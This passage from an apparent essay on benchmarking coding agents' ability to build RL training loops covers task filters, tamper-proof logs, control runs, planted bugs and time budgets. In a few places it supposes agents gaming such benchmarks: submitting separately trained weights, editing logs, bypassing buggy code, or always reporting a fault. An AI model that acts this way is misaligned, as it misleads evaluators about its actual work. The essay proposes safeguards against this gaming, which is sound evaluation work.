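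PostTrainBench-Lite, which OpenAI introduced with that system card, lets an agent run RL but does not require it. The test was far from saturated in Gao and colleagues' comparison of models, since GPT-5.5 closed only about half the gap between the untrained and official models. But a higher score would not necessarily mean more skill at RL, because an agent can still raise its score a lot with better SFT.

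Anthropic has used a general index as part of its risk evaluations. According to notes on the *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the company adapted Epoch AI's approach for Claude Mythos Preview, combining internal and public benchmarks into one score. This is a sensible way to notice that overall progress has sped up, but a poor way to detect a change in one skill, because a model could become much better at RL engineering while its average over many other tests hardly moved.

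One example of an agent doing this kind of work comes from OpenAI's own research. The news site The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model from a rather vague prompt. Kirgis and colleagues describe the claim more cautiously, writing that Sol "had helped" and saved researchers several weeks. They also note that OpenAI left the claim out of the 81-page system card.

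Post-training a commercial model very probably includes RL, so Sol may well have run a live loop at a much larger scale than any public benchmark requires. OpenAI's researchers had mature RL code, tested reward programs and working clusters for Sol to use. If Sol mostly chose data and settings for that system, it showed that a strong coding agent can operate an RL pipeline built by experts. It would have shown much more if it had also found and fixed faults that raised no error.

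## How could a benchmark show that an agent built a working loop?

OpenAI's account of Sol and Luna leaves unclear how much of the training loop was Sol's own work, and a higher score for Luna would not answer that question. A benchmark that grades only the trained model has the same weakness. To fix this, its designers have to choose tasks on which a training loop makes a difference to the score, then check that the agent's loop caused that difference.

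### Choosing tasks that need a loop

Designers can test a candidate task before any agent sees it. They train the target model in three separate ways on the same budget: the best SFT they can do, one round of filtered self-training (SFT on the model's own successful attempts), and online RL. They keep the task only if online RL clearly beats both alternatives. Filtered self-training that runs for many rounds on fresh attempts is already a closed loop, so it counts as online here. The budget has to include the cost of demonstrations, since a driver model that writes 10,000 solutions for the target model to copy may use little GPU time but many paid API calls.

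Gao and colleagues used a similar filter to choose practice tasks, not to compare training methods. They ran a small model and a stronger one on each candidate task, and kept the task only if the scores differed by at least 10 points. This filter and a check for unreliable grading cut the 315 candidates to 281.

ALFWorld would probably fail a filter based on training methods, because a short script can solve it and supply the demonstrations. Chen and Chen recommend reporting a script's score next to every success rate, which is also the easiest way to screen a task. To make the game harder, they had 30% of the script's manipulations fail. The script's success rate fell from 100% to 33.6%, but returned to 100% once it repeated any action that got the reply "Nothing happens". Making an environment less predictable therefore doesn't guarantee that a task needs RL.

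A task can fail the filter even if someone built it for RL. In NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, a coding agent created an RL environment in which a small vision model counts coloured stars. GRPO did not improve the model's accuracy, but SFT raised it from 25.0% to 96.9% on 64 test images. Because a program draws the stars, the correct answer for every image is available, and the agent can generate as many correctly labelled training examples as it needs.

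The filter takes a lot of work because it needs three well-tuned training pipelines for every candidate task, and a poorly tuned SFT baseline would let in tasks that don't need RL. Such tasks can also pass by chance. Suppose RL and SFT are equally good on 100 tasks, but the measured difference between them varies with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the designers keep every task on which RL wins by 5 points or more, about 16 will pass. Rerunning those tasks with new random seeds would remove most of them. The designers would also have to repeat the comparison as driver models improve, because a better driver can write better demonstrations.

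### Records the agent cannot edit

An agent might score well without building a loop, even on a well-chosen task, so the grader needs a record of the run. Some tools for this already exist. *Agent^2 RL-Bench* saves submissions and code revisions, and the training library rLLM sends the policy's requests through a gateway that records each token and its probability.

With these records and a saved copy of the weights from each update, a grader can test whether the rollouts came from updated weights. The grader recomputes the probability of each recorded token under the weights that supposedly produced it and compares it with the recorded one. Rounding will cause small differences, but Li, Zhou and Lan found that stale weights cause much larger ones as training goes on. A policy that never received new weights should therefore show large differences later in a run.

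A second record can show whether the environment and the training program have the same data for each step. In *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, Gou and Lu (2026) trained small policies on simulated control tasks and corrupted the data passed between the two programs, for example by replacing an observation with the previous one. When they kept a log on each side and compared the two step by step, they caught and located the fault in all 585 faulty runs, with no false alarms. The method had to work in principle because they define a fault as a difference between the two sides, so the more useful finding is that logging added a median of only 3% to the training time on Pendulum, one of the tasks.

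The comparison can't reveal a fault inside the environment, such as a reward rule that never checks whether the apple is hot. The comparison also helps only if the agent can't alter the logs, so the benchmark has to keep them outside the agent's workspace. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robot-learning tasks for coding agents, already does something similar. In one family of tasks, a trusted log counts the agent's simulator steps, and an attempt scores zero if the log is missing or the grader can't verify it.

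An agent could still run a real loop but submit a model it trained separately with SFT. To prevent this, the grader could accept only weights that appear in the recorded chain of updates.

### Control runs

The records can show that updated weights produced new rollouts, but not that this improved the model. To test whether it did, the graders can rerun the agent's code after the agent finishes, changing one thing at a time.

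The random-reward run shuffles the rewards among the rollouts in each group. Each group keeps the same number of successes, but the rewards no longer depend on what the policy did. In the frozen-collector run, the policy from the end of the warm-up generates all the rollouts, while the training program updates a separate copy. A third run continues SFT from the end of the warm-up with the same amount of compute.

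The scores in this table are invented. In each case, the SFT warm-up brought the target model to 40%.

| Agent | SFT only | Full loop | Random reward | Frozen collector | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 75% | 41% | 55% | The loop works and the task needs it |
| B | 74% | 75% | 41% | 55% | The loop works, but SFT does as well |
| C | 48% | 75% | 73% | 72% | The gain hardly depends on the reward |
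| D | 48% | 75% | 41% | 74% | The reward matters, but fresh rollouts don't |
| E | 48% | 42% | 40% | 41% | The loop ran but barely helped |

Agent A shows the pattern expected of a working loop. Its score falls by 34 points without a meaningful reward and by 20 without fresh rollouts, and the full loop beats continued SFT by 27. These differences overlap, so they can't be added together. Agent B built an equally good loop and deserves credit for it, but the designers should drop its task because another agent could get the same score with SFT.

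Agent D's scores may mean either that offline RL is enough for this task or that the new weights never reached the inference engine, so the "full loop" was using a frozen collector. The token records would show which. Agent E's scores could be due to a bug in the code, poor settings, or too short a run, and the scores alone give little indication of which.

Training on old rollouts can damage a model, so the update in the frozen-collector run should correct for their age, for example by importance sampling. Otherwise, a low score in this control run may only reflect that damage.

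### When random rewards help

A correct loop can also produce Agent C's pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove that the loop is a sham. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that even rewarding incorrect answers raised the scores of Qwen3-8B, but not those of the Llama and OLMo models tested.

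One explanation is that the Qwen models had seen the test questions before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Another explanation, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that when the training program clips its updates, random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's output is. Less varied output could raise a model's score if its most probable answers are often right.

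Memorised questions can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) got similar gains on newly generated arithmetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They compared two checkpoints of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general text training and one from soon after it moved on to more task-focused data. They trained both on the same fixed rollouts with the same random rewards, which amounts to applying both controls at once. Using rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, they trained each checkpoint 16 times. The later checkpoint started at 13.5% and reached 80.0% in its best run, but gained only 4.5 points on average. The earlier checkpoint never finished above 9.5%.

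A grader who did only one random-reward run could therefore reach the wrong conclusion, because the gain might come from abilities the model already had even though the agent's code works. Before releasing a task, the designers should run a trusted loop with random rewards and several seeds, and choose a target model that loses most of its gain under those rewards. Two of PostTrainBench's four base models would need this check because they belong to the same Qwen3 family as the model in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*.

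Each control run can use as much GPU time as the agent's own training run, so three controls can quadruple the total. Graders could reduce this by running the controls only for agents whose full loop beat the SFT baseline.

### Planting faults for the agent to find

Control runs test the loop that the agent built. To test whether the agent can diagnose a broken loop, designers can give it a training program with planted faults.

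*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair bugs in ordinary machine-learning code. It starts with working code for 22 MLE-bench competitions, into which an agent inserts bugs. The easiest set has one bug per project, and the hardest has between 23 and 60. Many of the bugs look like routine changes and come with a comment that justifies them. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 of the 22 projects when each had one bug, but only seven when each had five, three when each had ten, and two in the hardest set.

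The test score didn't reliably show whether an agent had fixed every bug. In the ten-bug projects, Opus 5.5's repaired code recovered an average of 92.2% of the original score, even though the agent left at least one bug in most projects. Wu and colleagues therefore had a judge model check each bug separately. They also required the program to keep running the parts that had contained the bugs, so that an agent couldn't bypass those parts instead of fixing them.

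Every model had more trouble with bugs that left the validation score intact. In one case, a label was off by one position, and the validation score stayed at 0.953 while the score on the real test fell to 0.017. Faults in an RL loop are often similarly silent, so agents would probably have trouble with many of them too.

Benchmark designers would have to change one of Wu and colleagues' rules before applying it to RL. The rule required bugs that did not crash the program to lower a project's score by more than three standard deviations, if the project's normal variation between runs was known. Many real faults in an RL loop would not meet this requirement. Gou and Lu had 728 runs with a fault but normal-looking learning curves, and in 723 of them the final policy scored no more than three standard deviations below policies from fault-free runs. A fault that does no harm in one run can still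 do harm in another, so a benchmark should give credit for finding it even if the score doesn't change. The benchmark should also include some loops with no faults, to catch agents that always report one.

Well-known bugs make poor test questions. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an agent create several benchmarks, including SilentTrain Bench, in which other agents repair training code that runs normally but performs worse than it should. The material for the benchmark included bug fixes from widely used libraries. A judge model reviewing the agent's drafts flagged two tasks based on textbook mistakes, such as forgetting to clear old gradients before an update. The tested agents had probably memorised the fixes, and they scored between 0.875 and 1 on these tasks.

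Preparing an RL version would have a moderate cost. Measuring ten faults separately, with three five-hour runs for each, would take 150 GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, the top of the range Rank and colleagues assume, that is $450 per training program.

### Environments without a published recipe

A task also needs to be unfamiliar to show that an agent can do more than follow a recipe. The ALFWorld result was hard to interpret partly because other researchers had already published training code and settings for the same simulator.

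*RLE-Bench* avoids some of this problem. In five of its tasks, an agent has to train a simulated humanoid robot to reproduce a 20-second movement such as a dance, a fight or a sprint. The agent receives the simulator and a reference PPO program, but can't search the web. The grader then tests the policy in a different simulator, with changes to the physics, delays and sensor noise that the agent hasn't seen.

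Other tasks in *RLE-Bench* show why hidden changes matter. When agents trained robot policies and could practise on the evaluation tasks, their practice results were within 5 points of their official scores. But when the final test included disturbances they had never seen, the official scores were lower than the practice results by 19 points in one simulator and 41 points in another.

The humanoid tasks require real RL engineering, but their policies have at most 10 million parameters and control joints rather than write text. The tasks therefore don't test the parts of the loop that are specific to language models, such as the token mask and the inference engine. A benchmark for language-model RL would need new text environments, and NVIDIA's star-counting example suggests that agents can help write them. Finding environments that need a loop would be harder. Designers would also have to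 keep replacing them, because solutions to public environments can end up in the training data of later models.

### Should agents be allowed to use ready-made frameworks?

An agent that uses rLLM mainly has to supply two functions, one that runs the policy on a task and one that scores the result. The library collects the rollouts, computes the advantages and updates the weights. A single command starts training on its built-in tasks. NVIDIA provides instructions for coding agents that use its own RL library, covering where to store large files, how to keep a diary of a long session, and how to run experiments one hypothesis at a time.

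With this help, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold got a small RL training run working on one GPU in about 40 minutes to an hour. It also implemented a recent RL method from a paper, wrote tests for it, and started a ten-hour training run. In that run, the method reached higher accuracy than DAPO in fewer steps, though it used many more tokens. NVIDIA was demonstrating its own software, and it recommends that a human review the agent's plan before the agent writes any code. But the demonstration gives good reason to doubt that building a loop is still as hard as the list of its parts suggests.

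A benchmark should arguably let agents use frameworks, because human engineers use them and someone using an agent to train a model would want it to do the same. The drawback is that, if frameworks do most of the engineering, the score may mainly measure whether an agent can fill in a configuration file. But a ban would be hard to enforce, because a driver model may have learned much of a popular library's code during its own training.

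It seems better to give every agent the same framework and choose tasks that test what the framework leaves out. The agent would still have to connect an unfamiliar environment, design a reward and work out why a run isn't improving. NVIDIA's list of common failures suggests that diagnosing runs remains difficult. Agents sometimes keep repeating runs with so few steps or such small batches that the results are uninformative, and NVIDIA relies on a human to notice. A common framework would also make the control runs easier, because graders could replace the scoring function without changing the rest of the agent's code.

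Written instructions can contain the judgement that the benchmark is supposed to measure. Instructions about disk space are harmless, but a rule to check for groups with identical rewards gives away part of the diagnosis. GPT-5.4's gains on PostTrainBench show that written guidance can have a large effect on scores. Benchmarks should therefore report scores with and without such instructions. A separate, smaller task could test whether an agent can write a loop from scratch.

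### Do short budgets understate agents?

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one GPU, while Rank and colleagues note that developers' post-training takes thousands of GPU-hours. An agent might know how to build a good loop but sensibly decide that it doesn't have time. When they tested different time limits, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours, so the limit held back at least one agent.

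Short time limits are especially hard on RL because the agent gets no benefit until it has finished building the loop. Suppose building it takes four hours and each update then takes 15 minutes. A 40-hour limit leaves time for 144 updates, six times as many as the 24 that fit in a ten-hour limit.

More time would not help every agent, since many stopped long before the ten hours were up. A benchmark should therefore test each agent on at least two time budgets. If the agent's loop does worse than SFT on the short budget but better on the long one, it needed more time. If the agent stops early on both, or its loop never improves, lack of time is a poor explanation for the failure. Designers could also limit GPU-hours separately from the time spent writing and debugging code, so that an agent doesn't have to give up training updates to check its work carefully. *RLE-Bench* already sets separate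 limits on time and simulator steps in some tasks.

Repeated attempts matter as much as longer ones. Rerunning an agent's finished code with new seeds tests whether that loop is reliable, but testing whether the agent can reliably build one requires fresh attempts at the whole task. Three successes in three attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Ten successes in ten attempts would raise that lower limit to 74%.

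This benchmark would be expensive. Three attempts at one task with a 10-hour budget and three with a 40-hour budget would use up to 150 GPU-hours. Running all three controls for every attempt could bring the total to 600 hours, or about $1,800 at $3 an hour. Ten such tasks would cost up to $18,000 per agent before API fees, compared with at most $840 in GPU time for one pass through PostTrainBench's 28 tasks.
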